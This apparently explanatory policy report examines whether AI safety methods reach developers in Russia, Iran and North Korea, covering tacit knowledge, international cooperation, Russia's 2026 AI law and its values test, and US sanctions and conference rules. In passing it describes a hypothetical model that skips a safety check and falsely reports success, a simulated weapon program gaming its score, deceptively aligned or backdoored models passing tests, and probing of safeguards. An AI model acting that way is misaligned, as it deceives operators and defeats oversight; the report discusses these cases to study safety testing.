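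The spread of large language models is good evidence for the objection. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) studied how other developers came to build models like OpenAI's GPT-3, and judged that expertise had been the second-largest obstacle, after computing power. OpenAI had not released its training software, but Nvidia published a free code library, Megatron-LM, and several teams, including Meta, used it for their own large models. A graduate student who had reproduced the smaller GPT-2 said that a high-school student could do it with this code and enough money.

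That may be an exaggeration, since one of the main developers of GPT-NeoX-20B told Cottier that Megatron-LM and a similar tool were frustrating and slow to work with, but was still glad to have them. Cottier could not measure how much Megatron-LM helped but thought that it had significantly lowered the talent barrier. Within about two years, downloadable software could partly substitute for a skill that only a few laboratories had in 2020.

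One reply is that published code is often missing or poor. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) reports that only a third of researchers share their data, that even fewer share their source code, and that the shared code is often incomplete or badly documented. This reply is weak for interpretability, where many of the best-known tools come with working code.

A better argument is that developers can run a method from its code without being able to tell whether the result means anything. For example, Heap and colleagues found some interpretability scores misleading, and a mistake of this kind produces no error message. A bad safety test may pass the model, which is the result most developers hope for.

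*A City upon a Hill* (2021) shows a similar pattern in a single case from software engineering, in which researchers tried to repeat another team's experiment. They carried out every activity satisfactorily except the analysis, because they lacked the specialised statistical knowledge needed to interpret the results. They also doubted that one success in one area meant they could manage without the original team's help next time, and went back to interview its members.

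The reply also has a limit, because researchers keep turning judgement into instructions. Anyone can now follow the advice of Heap and colleagues to check results against a random model, and someone could write software that plants known cases of deception in every evaluation. Isolated teams would then be behind only on lessons that nobody has written down yet. But because the field changes so quickly, those lessons may matter most for the newest models.

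### AI assistants as a substitute for colleagues

AI assistants may already supply some of the missing expertise. Li and colleagues built an AI agent that reads a machine-learning paper and tries to write working code for it. The agent looks at the code of related papers to work out what the authors reused or changed. It then runs its own code and corrects it using the error messages and results. It also reproduces groups of similar papers, collects the tricks that recur, and applies them to the new paper. These steps correspond to Collins's relational, somatic and collective knowledge.

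The team tested the agent on 40 recent papers. The results of the programs it wrote differed from those of the official code by about 10 per cent on average, roughly a quarter better than the strongest earlier system. Most of the team worked at Chinese universities, and one member worked at Alibaba. Without talking to a paper's authors, a Russian engineer with a similar agent could recover much of what the paper leaves out.

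But the test favours knowledge that can be recovered without personal contact. Li and colleagues define tacit knowledge as the decisions that an agent can't work out from the paper alone but can work out from related papers, their code and trial runs. This excludes anything that only a conversation could reveal. Their agent can also detect errors by comparing its results with those reported in the paper. A team checking its own new model for deception has no published results to compare against.

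Zheng (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Learning by Collaborating in the Age of AI*. Zheng argues that as AI makes information and technical work easier to get, mentors should concentrate on judgement, ethics and the design of whole research projects. The proposal concerns training in data-driven research generally, and the paper does not compare people who had mentors with people who had only AI. It does suggest that AI assistants will help isolated teams most with tasks that published code had already made easier.

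Assistants are improving quickly, however, and may become capable of judgement too. *Expert Survey* suggests that governments encourage the use of AI models to speed up research on reliability and security in particular. But if developers in Russia or Iran use the same Chinese model as both assistant and test subject, they have to trust the judgement of the system they are checking. Using a different model as the assistant would reduce this problem, but it might share the first one's blind spots, especially if both learned from similar data.

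### Whether rivals could supply the contact deliberately

If contact matters, governments could arrange it, as the United States and Russia did for their weapons scientists. Bucknall and colleagues ask which areas of AI safety suit such cooperation. They consider whether joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Of the four areas they assess, they judge verification and protocols less difficult than infrastructure and evaluations.

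| Area | Examples | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Often confirms claims without improving a model, but inspectors could learn about hardware and security |
| Protocols | Safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident | Mostly writes down shared knowledge, but countries may push standards that suit themselves |
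| Infrastructure | Shared computing clusters, software for testing models | The same machines and programs could help build stronger or harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Tests of a model's safety or its ability to hack | Ways of drawing out a model's best performance can also improve it, and some tests touch on national secrets |

These are broad judgements. Bucknall and colleagues say governments should not avoid the two harder areas altogether, and their conclusions vary within each area. High-level testing software, such as the UK government's Inspect, probably reveals nothing sensitive. Testing models for false or biased answers is safer than testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

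RAND is more restrictive and suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical matters with China and discuss risk-management protocols or incident reporting instead. Many safety methods also improve capabilities, and RAND adds some less obvious examples. A developer could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Interpretability findings have in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which are particularly useful to developers who can't buy the best chips.

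RAND also worries that better safety methods, or "seatbelts and brakes", might encourage China to put AI into more military and critical systems, where it would still be unreliable enough to cause an accident. American officials made the same argument about Pakistan's weapons. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but thinks that even a few months' lead could be important.

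The safest kinds of cooperation seem to transfer the least know-how. An engineer would not learn to recognise an AI incident from a shared definition of one, and neither side would gain new skills from a protocol that sets out what both already know. Experience probably matters a great deal in evaluation, which is one of the two areas where Bucknall and colleagues consider cooperation harder. If isolated developers lack tacit knowledge, RAND's advice would protect American secrets but leave those developers without most of the knowledge they are missing.

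Research on evaluation methods may be a useful exception. Bucknall and colleagues mention joint work on whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data and on the basic science of evaluation, which is less likely to reveal sensitive details of current systems. They also think jointly testing systems for monitoring AI is less risky than jointly testing the models. Such projects would let researchers practise interpreting doubtful results together.

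RAND values personal contact mainly because even limited meetings could build some trust and make serious cooperation easier later. The history of U.S.-China nuclear relations shows how long personal relationships can last. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, traces them back to the political opening of the early 1970s, when China was far behind and eager to learn. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, say their joint work with Chinese experts between 2014 and 2020 built on long relationships between the two countries' scientists.

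Official engagement on nuclear security has since broken down. Unofficial meetings continue, and NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, helped host one near Beijing in July 2026 (NTI, 2026). Such contact can evidently survive bad political relations, though we can't infer how much technical knowledge experts exchange from the fact that they still meet.

### From China to Russia, Iran and North Korea

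Most of this writing concerns China, and only part of it applies to Russia, Iran and North Korea. RAND argues for engagement largely because China develops some of the world's most advanced AI. Those three countries do not, so the United States has less to fear from their models and less to learn from their researchers. Existing research ties with the United States also differ. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers since 2017. They also cite the 2024 interim report on the safety of advanced AI, on which 30 countries worked together, including the United States and China. Russia, Iran and North Korea were not among them.

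The criteria used by Bucknall and colleagues still apply, but applying them here would probably lead to different conclusions. Joint work with an Iranian university is unlikely to advance the world's most capable AI, but it could help Iran catch up, and a smaller developer may gain more from the same advice than a Chinese laboratory would. The worry about seatbelts and brakes may be stronger for a country at war. When Wang asked about accidents with military AI, Ding gave the example of a drone that enters contested waters by mistake or because someone has hacked it. Russia and Iran both make military drones, so the rest of the world has some interest in their control systems working properly, although greater reliability would also make the drones better weapons.

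Ding's example of successful technical cooperation involved Russia, which gives Russia a precedent that Iran and North Korea lack. But that cooperation was between nuclear scientists, and it ended years before the current generation of AI models. An AI version would have to begin with different people and in worse political conditions. UN rules on scientific cooperation would make even a modest exchange with North Korea difficult.

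If safety methods need personal contact to spread, Russian engineers could learn them from Chinese colleagues, who may have learned them from Americans. Peking University has interpretability researchers, and staff of Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the Singapore Consensus on safety research. This route would suit Russian companies particularly well, because they already build on Chinese models and the people who know those models best are in China. Chinese developers would have to be willing to discuss their safety work as well as their training methods.

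## The case that demand, not access, is the constraint

A developer in Moscow could read every safety paper and have experienced colleagues to consult, yet still not use the methods. Testing a model for deception takes engineers away from other work and may delay a release. If the test finds something, the company has to deal with a problem its customers hadn't noticed. Companies usually accept the extra work and delay because a regulator, a large customer or their own staff insist on it. According to the demand argument, few people with power over developers in Russia, Iran or North Korea insist on such testing, and the three governments mainly want models that obey political and moral rules.

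Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer lacks access to this research or has no demand for it. A company that never tests its models for deception may not know how, or may see no reason to. One way to find out is to watch what happens when a state asks developers to prove how their models behave, as Russia began to do in 2026.

### What the Russian law rewards

Vladimir Putin signed Federal Law No. 243-FZ on 26 July 2026. Its general provisions took effect on 1 September, but developers' duties begin only on 1 March 2027, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). The law covers "large foundation models", which have at least one billion parameters, can perform many different tasks and can serve as a basis for other software.

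Kuteynikov and Popovets call the parameter count a relatively crude threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, using 10²³ arithmetic operations in training is instead one sign of a general-purpose model. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a one-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens needs 6 × 10²¹, about a seventeenth of the European figure. A law against dangerous capabilities would hardly start with models this small. The threshold makes more sense as a way to supervise a whole industry, and Kuteynikov and Popovets judge that the law does more to support and control developers than to manage risk.

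The government had published a much broader draft in March, which covered the rights of individuals and the duties of companies that deploy AI. Lawyers and businesses criticised it heavily, and by June the government had replaced it. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), the replacement also left out provisions on "trusted models" and the detailed division of liability. Liability often creates demand for safety, because a bank that must pay for its chatbot's mistakes has a reason to look for them. In August, sl.legal noted that the authorities had not yet set specific penalties for breaking the new law.

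The law lets a developer apply for one of two statuses, "sovereign" or "national". For both, Russian public bodies or Russian citizens without a second citizenship must control the company, and it must process and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. The model must also conform to Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The other conditions differ between the two statuses. The computing requirements come from a draft regulation that the Ministry of Digital Development published in November.

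| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | A Russian company at every stage | A Russian company decides its essential characteristics |
| Foreign components | None, since the whole model must be Russian | Allowed under an open-source licence |
| Repeating or changing the training | The developer must be able to reproduce the whole process | The developer must be free to train the model further |
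| Computing cluster (draft) | At least 4 exaflops | At least 1 exaflop |

An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, about what a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips can do at 16-bit precision. Few universities or small firms in Russia could meet that condition. National status is the realistic option for most of the large companies, which build on Chinese models.

In return, developers get priority for state support, and the government may reserve whole sectors for models with one of the statuses. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as an example, and Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Григоренко* (2026) reports that officials want to introduce the models first in critical infrastructure. Other models already working in a reserved sector by March 2027 could stay until September 2032 if they keep their data in Russia. The values test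 is voluntary, but passing it gives developers access to state procurement, according to BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026). Sber and Yandex depend so heavily on the state that they would find it hard to skip the test.

### How the values test would work

The values come from a decree by the President of Russia, *Указ Президента РФ от 09.11.2022 N 809* (2022), which lists patriotism, the strong family, mercy, justice and the priority of the spiritual over the material, among others. Somebody has to turn this list into questions with right and wrong answers.

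In August the ministry was working on a scheme with two security agencies, the FSB and the FSTEC. Under the plan at that stage, as Kuteynikov and Popovets describe it, a developer would have to reveal how its model was built and how it filtered content. Accredited laboratories would then check what the model said and look for ways around its safeguards, and the ministry would make the decision. The government had not adopted the necessary resolution by early October. The ministry published its draft on 27 November, with a planned start date of 1 March 2027, and the text was still a draft at the end of November.

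The draft names a single tester, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, whose work the federal budget would fund. A developer would first test the model itself. It would then send the institute a description of the algorithms, components and training process, and let it ask the model any number of questions, with no limits on content, according to Kommersant's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* (2026). The institute would compare the answers with reference data, partly using other neural networks as graders, according to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026). Neither report mentions attempts to bypass safeguards, although unrestricted questioning would allow them.

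Securing the status would require more than a pass. The ministry would check the application and send it to the security agencies for approval, and a government commission would make the final decision (Sostav.ru's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026)).

Officials and companies disagreed about whether to keep the questions secret. A government working group discussed Yandex's proposed concept for the test on 13 August, according to Meduza's *Yandex reportedly developed a test to measure AI’s ‘spiritual and moral values’* (2026). The FSB wanted the data kept confidential so that developers could not train their models to pass. Business representatives answered that a secret test would slow development. The November draft seems to favour the companies, since it provides for publishing the tasks openly and updating them no more than once a year.

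The FSB's worry applies equally to safety tests, and Cotra has raised a similar doubt about the alignment scores that Western labs report. Under the draft, a company could train on the published tasks for months before applying.

The ministry expects compliance to cost developers 498 million roubles (about $6 million) over six years. This covers preparing applications, correcting faults, giving the institute access and disputing its results. If only the four leading companies applied, each would pay about $1.5 million, far less than a thousand H100s would cost. For companies of this size, the political test would cost little compared with what the status could bring them.

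The timing supports the demand argument. The working group discussed Yandex's concept 18 days after Putin signed the law, and the draft rules followed in about four months, without help from foreign evaluators. But officials had announced the requirement before the law passed, so the companies had longer to prepare than these dates suggest. Yandex's concept also fell short of a working test, and comparing answers with a reference list is much easier than looking for deception. The episode shows that Russian developers and officials can organise a model evaluation when the state wants one, but it is weaker evidence that they could organise a good test for deception.

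### Obeying the censor and being safe

Political testers judge whether a model's answers are acceptable, but safety testers need to know whether the model would deceive its users, escape their control or help somebody do serious harm, and its answers may not reveal this.

Suppose a power company uses a model to plan maintenance and restart equipment. The model passes a values test by giving the approved answer to every question about Crimea and the family. An engineer then tells it to run a pressure check before restarting a pump. The check keeps timing out, so the model skips it, restarts the pump and falsely reports that the check succeeded. A second model reports the failed check and waits for instructions. It also stops when an operator tells it to and refuses to help a user make a nerve agent. It would presumably fail the values test, because when asked about Ukraine it says that Russia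 started an unjustified war, but it is much safer to connect to a pump.

The two kinds of testing overlap. Russian law forbids making explosives at home, so a test of conformity with the law could include requests for bomb recipes, and developers can train both kinds of refusal with the same methods. But a question with a reference answer cannot catch the skipped pressure check, because the dangerous model's report looks the same as an honest one. To find the lie, a tester has to compare the report with what the model did.

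Political training might even make a model less honest. Some official positions contradict much of the text a model learns from. Developers who reward the official answer anyway may be teaching the model to prioritize pleasing the grader over reporting what it has learned. This is a conjecture, and the effect may be limited to a few political topics, but researchers could test for it in any model with open weights.

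### What Russian chatbots refuse to say

The best-known case of a Russian AI system refusing a political question annoyed the authorities. In May 2024 the former president Dmitry Medvedev complained that Alice, Yandex's voice assistant, would not answer a question about Ukrainian monuments to Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader who collaborated with the Nazis. He called Alice's creator a coward and hinted that Yandex's managers should be labelled foreign agents (Dobrynin 2025, *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI*). Journalists later found that Alice also refused to discuss Putin.

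Yandex apparently thought silence was the safer policy, but Medvedev treated it as disloyalty. The demand is therefore for politically acceptable answers as well as refusals. The nationalist philosopher Aleksandr Dugin has asked for a Russian AI that would answer "without thinking" that Kyiv, Kharkiv and Odesa belong to Russia.

These are anecdotes, so they can't be used to calculate a refusal rate or compare companies. To measure refusals properly, researchers would need to ask Russian and foreign models the same political questions many times and in several languages, mix in harmless questions about similar people and places, and count refusals, evasions and false answers separately. They would also need to identify what produced each refusal, because a separate filter can block a question before the model sees it, and such a refusal is not evidence of how the developer trained the model.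 The August plan's requirement to disclose filtering mechanisms suggests that officials expect developers to use them.

Censorship also takes resources. Dobrynin describes how Chinese developers censor their models both by selecting training data and by adjusting the finished model, and argues that a similarly tight system would greatly strain Russia's limited computing power. The engineers who do this work could otherwise run safety tests, so political demand may displace some safety work that a company would have done on its own.

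### Russian demand for control and reliability

The evidence on the other side is stronger than the attention to the values test might suggest. On 26 November, at the AI Journey conference in Moscow, Putin said that models trained on foreign values would suggest those values to millions of people (Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026)). The same day, he called for human control over what AI agents do and for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, but without excessive bans (RBC's *Путин напомнил о «черном октябре», говоря о регулировании ИИ* (2026)). Specialists call October 2026 "black October", the phrase in RBC's headline, because of the growth in cyberattacks using AI. Putin also wanted to protect citizens and businesses from AI incidents (Vedomosti's *Путин призвал защитить критическую инфраструктуру от инцидентов с ИИ* (2026)).

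Russia's leaders want more than obedience to political rules, since they have also called for human control over agents, a central aim of alignment research. But that call was made in a speech and binds nobody until an agency turns it into a rule, while the values test already has a named laboratory, a procedure and a planned starting date. Putin also seems to use "safety" more broadly than alignment researchers do, counting foreign opinions as a safety problem. TV Rain quotes him as saying that Russia must itself control the "safety, quality and behaviour" of its models to keep out the influence of foreign values.

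Some of the law's duties could help with safety in the narrower sense. From March 2027, developers of sovereign and national models must take measures to secure them, set rules for operating them, and keep enough technical documentation for others to judge whether they are safe to use. The condition that a sovereign developer can reproduce its training would help engineers investigate faults. If a model started to conceal errors, for instance, they could repeat the training without a suspect batch of data to see whether the problem disappeared. The effect of these duties will depend on what the authorities accept as a secure model.

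The institute that would run the values test has worked on related problems for years. Its director lectured on the subject in *Доверенный искусственный интеллект* ("Trusted Artificial Intelligence") (Аветисян, 2023). The word "trusted" comes from computer security, where it usually means that a system has no hidden functions and that outsiders cannot easily tamper with it. In May 2026, three of the institute's staff presented a draft standard for the secure development of AI software in *Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ* (Падарян, Соснина и Турдаков, 2026).

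This tradition may be the closest thing in Russia to a demand for alignment research. A company that puts a Chinese model into a power station has good reason to ask whether someone has planted a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when given a secret trigger. A deceptively aligned model would also pass its tests, although nobody planted the fault. Methods for finding one of these faults might help find the other, and a security agency would pay to search for backdoors even if it had never heard of alignment.

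In the institute's slides, Падарян and colleagues write that people are already ignoring proposals for AI self-regulation, and other initiatives, that lack clear criteria and tools for checking compliance. They don't name any examples, but Sber, Yandex and other companies signed a voluntary code of AI ethics in 2021, and the remark is a reason not to count such a signature as evidence of demand. They also want requirements for trusted systems to match what existing technology can verify. Their own institute may soon have to test for "mercy" and the priority of the spiritual over the material, and it is hard to see how either could meet that standard.

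Commercial demand doesn't depend on the state. Sber is a bank, and an AI agent that sends money to the wrong account costs it money whether or not the agent's answers about the family match the state's views. Such losses give companies a reason to look for frequent, visible errors, but much less reason to look for failures that haven't happened yet or whose victims are outside the company.

### Whether values testers could become safety testers

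A team that tests models for political conformity would practise several skills that safety testers need. It would have to write questions that a model cannot easily evade, find wordings that get around a filter, and check whether the neural networks that grade the answers agree with human judges.

The institute would also have unusually good access. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (solving 0.9999ⁿ = 0.05). Companies often limit how many questions outside evaluators can ask and what they can ask about. The institute would have no such limits, so it could look for rare failures if somebody asked it to.

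But Kommersant's list of the documents developers would have to supply does not include the model's parameters. Without these, the institute would see only the model's answers and could not train sparse autoencoders or use most other interpretability methods. Its experience would therefore help more with misuse, where the dangerous answer is visible, than with deception, where the answer looks fine. The institute's staff would also learn to look for what their clients care about, so if their job is to find disloyal answers, they would have little reason to investigate polite and loyal ones.

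If the Russian government later decided that it wanted safety tests, it could add them with little extra work, because the laboratory, the access and the procedure would already be in place. This supports the demand argument, since the government would only have to decide to run the tests and would need nothing more from abroad.

### Iran and North Korea

The Russian law doesn't show what the Iranian and North Korean governments ask of their developers, and it remains unclear whether either has officially demanded safety testing or a political test like Russia's. Authoritarian states may want different things from AI, particularly since their developers differ so much.

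In Iran, universities do much of the AI work, and academics have to satisfy journals and reviewers as well as the state. A doctoral student in Tehran may study interpretability because it is a good way to publish abroad. This kind of demand could produce competent research without any official interest, but it would not lead a ministry or company to use the results.

In North Korea the state is practically the only customer. A government so concerned with control has an obvious interest in weapons and other machines that do exactly what it orders, so it might value some alignment methods highly. The battle simulation that 38 North described shows how this interest could go unmet. No army would want a program that holds its fire to protect its score, but officers can only demand a check for this if they know it happens.

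Demand depends partly on access. Engineers and officials learn some of what to worry about at conferences, in shared projects and from colleagues who have seen a model fail. A Russian company may show no interest in deceptive alignment because nobody on its staff has worked with someone who takes the problem seriously. If so, more contact would create some of the missing demand, and lifting restrictions could matter even where no developer is asking for help today.

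## How far sanctions and conference rules restrict exchange

US sanctions put few limits on what a researcher in Moscow or Tehran may read, but they can keep that researcher from presenting a paper at a leading conference or getting regular help from an American colleague. Most of the relevant rules are American because US organisations run the largest AI conferences and the best-known websites for sharing code and models.

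### Reading papers

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the President block foreign property or forbid transactions after declaring an emergency. Congress excluded publications from this power in 1988 and widened the exclusion in 1994. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, the President cannot use the law to restrict the import or export of "any information or informational materials", whatever their format. OFAC (2026) confirmed this in its June guidance on Russia.

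The exclusion does not cover material under certain export controls, but these hardly affect published research. The Commerce Department's export rules do not apply to technology or software published without limits on who may pass it on. They also do not apply to fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists normally share widely and have not agreed to keep secret. A preprint about sparse autoencoders meets both tests. A company might need a licence to send confidential notes on catching deceptive models abroad, depending on their content and destination, because such notes would meet neither test.

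North Korea is a partial exception. Under the sanctions regulations OFAC published in the Federal Register (2018), the exemption for information does not cover dealings with certain people and organisations that the United States has also blocked under a law implementing UN measures. For almost everyone else in the three countries, US law leaves published safety papers and published training recipes equally available.

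### Downloading code and models

Published code is also outside the export rules, but a company that hosts code stores users' files, manages their accounts and answers their questions, and each of these can count as a service under sanctions. The company bears the legal risk, so it has a reason to be cautious even where the law is unclear.

Access to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, depends heavily on the company's decisions and the licences it holds. GitHub restricted accounts in Iran in 2019, then announced in January 2021 that OFAC had licensed it to offer its full service there, which improved access for ordinary Iranian programmers. In April 2022, the month in which the Treasury blocked Sberbank, one of Russia's leading AI developers, GitHub suspended accounts linked to the bank, including those of its AI laboratory. Losing an account mainly stops people from contributing, because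 visitors can usually download public code without one.

Meta has required people to give their details and accept a licence before downloading Llama, and Google has set similar conditions for Gemma. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their main open models, and Alibaba runs its own model-sharing site, ModelScope. The conditions on American models may put safety research at a slight disadvantage, since some of the best free interpretability tools, such as Gemma Scope, are built for those models, although anyone who has the files can copy them for others.

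OpenAI and Anthropic have left Russia, Iran and North Korea off their lists of supported countries. Researchers there cannot copy models that run only on the companies' computers, so they have to use open-weight models or find a way around the block.

### Publishing papers

Journal and conference reviewers criticise a paper and editors ask for changes, so the published version may differ a good deal from the first draft. OFAC once treated some of this work as a service to an embargoed country. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, it had ruled that journals needed government permission to edit papers from such countries, but reversed the ruling in 2004. Journals run by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) could therefore go on reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan.

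Later that year OFAC went further and issued general licences, which anyone can use without applying, for publishing work from Cuba, Sudan and Iran. The current Iranian licence, the eCFR's *Authorized transactions necessary and ordinarily incident to publishing*, lets Americans help write and substantively edit publications. They may not do this with the Iranian government, but universities, research institutions and their staff do not count as government under this licence. An American and an Iranian professor can therefore co-write a paper on alignment.

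Writing code together for a joint paper might be illegal. The publishing licence does not authorise services "for the development, production, or design of software" in either direction, or customised consulting beyond what publishing needs. A cautious university lawyer could therefore allow a joint article but forbid joint work on its code, which is often a large part of the result in interpretability.

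OFAC's explanation of the 2004 licences, *Cuban Assets Control Regulations, Sudanese Sanctions Regulations, Iranian Transactions Regulations*, implies that the exemption for information does not protect everything a publisher does, because OFAC wrote that the licences covered publishing activities that would otherwise involve a prohibited trade in services. This matters for Russia because OFAC's *Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations* (2022) contain no publishing licence. They define property to include "services of any nature whatsoever", and a licence under another programme, such as Iran's, does not authorise anything under them. OFAC had added no numbered licences to the regulations by April 2025, according to CustomsMobile's *Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations*, although it can also post licences on its website.

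Most Russian researchers do not need such a licence, because the blocking rules apply only to people and organisations on the SDN list and to entities in which they own half or more. A professor at an ordinary Iranian university has clearer permission to publish in an American journal than a professor at a listed Russian institute, even though the United States has a much broader trade ban on Iran than on Russia.

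*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blog analysis, notes that no court has ruled on whether peer review counts as a service. The closest precedent it cites is a 2024 settlement in which OFAC accepted that, under certain conditions, letting blocked people speak at public conferences was not a prohibited service. One condition was that nobody gave the speakers technical assistance, and a reviewer who explains how to fix an experiment might be providing it.

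In 2019, after the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, IEEE stopped the company's employees from reviewing papers. IEEE lifted the restriction after Commerce clarified that its export controls did not cover peer review. The Treasury, which administers separate sanctions rules, has issued no similar clarification about organisations on its SDN list.

### Help and training

The rules differ most when an American gives somebody individual help. The table compares the three US programmes.

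| | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main US ban | Dealings with listed people and organisations, plus some trade and services | Most trade in goods, technology and services | All exports of goods, services and technology, and any dealings with the government |
| Reviewing and editing papers | Open to unlisted authors, with no specific licence for listed ones | General licence that includes universities | No general licence for publishing |
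| Teaching or mentoring | Mostly open to unlisted people | Some licences for education | No general licence since 2018 |

Suppose an American mentor at SPAR, the remote mentoring programme, wants to take on three students. The student at an unlisted university in St Petersburg is the easiest case, because no general ban covers teaching Russians. Advising a Russian company might be riskier. A ban on supplying IT consultancy and design services to anyone in Russia took effect in September 2024, and testing a company's chatbot under contract could count as consultancy.

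The student in Tehran would need an exception to the ban on services. The Iranian regulations include a licence for certain educational activities, according to CustomsMobile. OFAC's 2014 General License G also let American universities teach Iranians some online courses, but in science and technology it covered only introductory undergraduate ones. A research project on deceptive models is much more advanced, so the mentor might have to apply for a specific licence, which volunteers seldom have the time or the lawyers to do.

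A student in Pyongyang has practically no legal way to take part in research exchange. The eCFR's *Prohibited exportation or reexportation of goods, services, or technology to North Korea* applies to US persons wherever they live. Under OFAC's *Exportation and reexportation of goods, services, or technology*, the ban also covers services they perform outside North Korea if someone there benefits. A licence for non-governmental organisations included educational activities until 2018, when OFAC reissued the regulations and removed that part.

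A short email may be legal even where a mentoring programme is not. IEEPA does not let the President regulate personal communication that transfers nothing of value, but it is unclear when technical advice counts as something of value. Answering one question about a paper probably seems harmless to most researchers. Debugging someone's experiment every Friday looks more like a service, though it would pass on far more of the tacit knowledge discussed earlier.

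These US rules apply to Americans and people acting in the United States. Researchers in Beijing or London follow other laws, so an isolated team can look for a teacher among them.

### Russian institutes on the SDN list

Two Russian institutes on the list have almost the same name. AIRI, the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit in Moscow. RAIRI, the Russian Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, belongs to the Russian Academy of Sciences and has a different Moscow address. OpenSanctions, a public database of sanctions, has separate entries for them, titled *Autonomous Non Profit Organization Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* and *Russian Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences*.

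The Treasury added RAIRI to its sanctions list in August 2024, according to *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions*, an article by the Chinese AI news outlet Machine Heart. AIRI appears to have been added at about the same time, since its OFAC reference number, 50050, is close to RAIRI's, 50053. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* also lists another part of the Academy, the Kharkevich Institute, which works on information transmission.

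| Organisation | Role | Date of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Sberbank | State-controlled bank that makes GigaChat | April 2022 |
| Skoltech | Graduate university of science and technology in Moscow | August 2022 |
| Tinkoff Bank, now T-Bank | Bank that makes T-Pro and T-Lite | July 2023 |
| RAIRI | AI institute of the Academy of Sciences | August 2024 |
| AIRI | Non-profit AI institute | Probably August 2024 |
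| Kharkevich Institute | Academy institute for information transmission | No later than July 2026 |

The table is incomplete, but it includes two of Russia's four leading developers and several places where a young researcher might learn to do safety research. An American who deals with any of these organizations on safety faces the same restrictions as one who wants to sell them something.

### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

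The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the most important in AI research. On 23 March 2026 its organiser, a non-profit foundation in California, published a handbook for authors with a new clause on sanctions. The clause described peer review, editing and publishing as services that US law forbids for people representing sanctioned institutions, so NeurIPS could not accept their papers. The handbook linked to OFAC's general search tool for looking up those institutions.

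OFAC's search tool covers many lists besides the SDN list, and their legal effects differ. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC were on a list of Chinese companies with military links, which bars Americans from trading the companies' publicly listed securities but does not restrict reviewing their papers. OFAC strongly advises users to check the code beside each result to see what it means. Anyone who searched only for the name would have concluded that Huawei could not submit papers. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) wrongly placed Huawei and SMIC on the SDN list.

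The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March by asking Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) said it would stop funding trips to the conference. It would also stop counting NeurIPS papers as research results in its funding programmes, Reuters reported.

NeurIPS apologised later that day. In a statement now on the page for *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), it blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and said it had never meant to exclude more people than the law required. The corrected rule applied only to those on the SDN list, and Baptista reported for Reuters that the conference's earlier restrictions had gone no further. Despite the apology, CAST was still refusing in April to count papers from the 2026 conference, according to The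 Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

The correction helped Huawei but not the listed Russian institutes. Under NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, the conference rejects submissions from anyone on the SDN list and any person or institution it "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with" someone on the list. The page attributes the list to the State Department, but OFAC, which is part of the Treasury, maintains it.

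The word "affiliated" could cover many people. The handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) requires authors to list every current affiliation in their public profiles, including consulting for one day a week. A lecturer at an unlisted Moscow university who also works part-time at AIRI would have to disclose both jobs and might be excluded because of the AIRI job. A Russian citizen who works only at an unlisted university can submit, since the rule concerns institutions and not nationality.

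China had much more influence over NeurIPS than Russia has. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts mainland Chinese institutions' share of accepted papers at roughly 12 to 15 per cent, and people who studied in China contribute to far more. Chinese researchers also do a lot of the unpaid reviewing. A Russian boycott would hardly affect the programme. But even China only got NeurIPS to correct a mistake, and NeurIPS did not give up what it regards as its legal duty.

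### The paper that ICLR accepted and then rejected

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading AI conference, went further and rejected a paper it had already accepted, according to Machine Heart, which relied on a social-media post. The paper introduced "cadrille", a system that turns images, text or three-dimensional scans into code for computer-aided design. Four reviewers scored it 8 and one scored it 6, and on 26 January 2026 the conference accepted it for an oral presentation. On 18 April, less than a week before the conference opened, the organisers rejected it because of a link to RAIRI.

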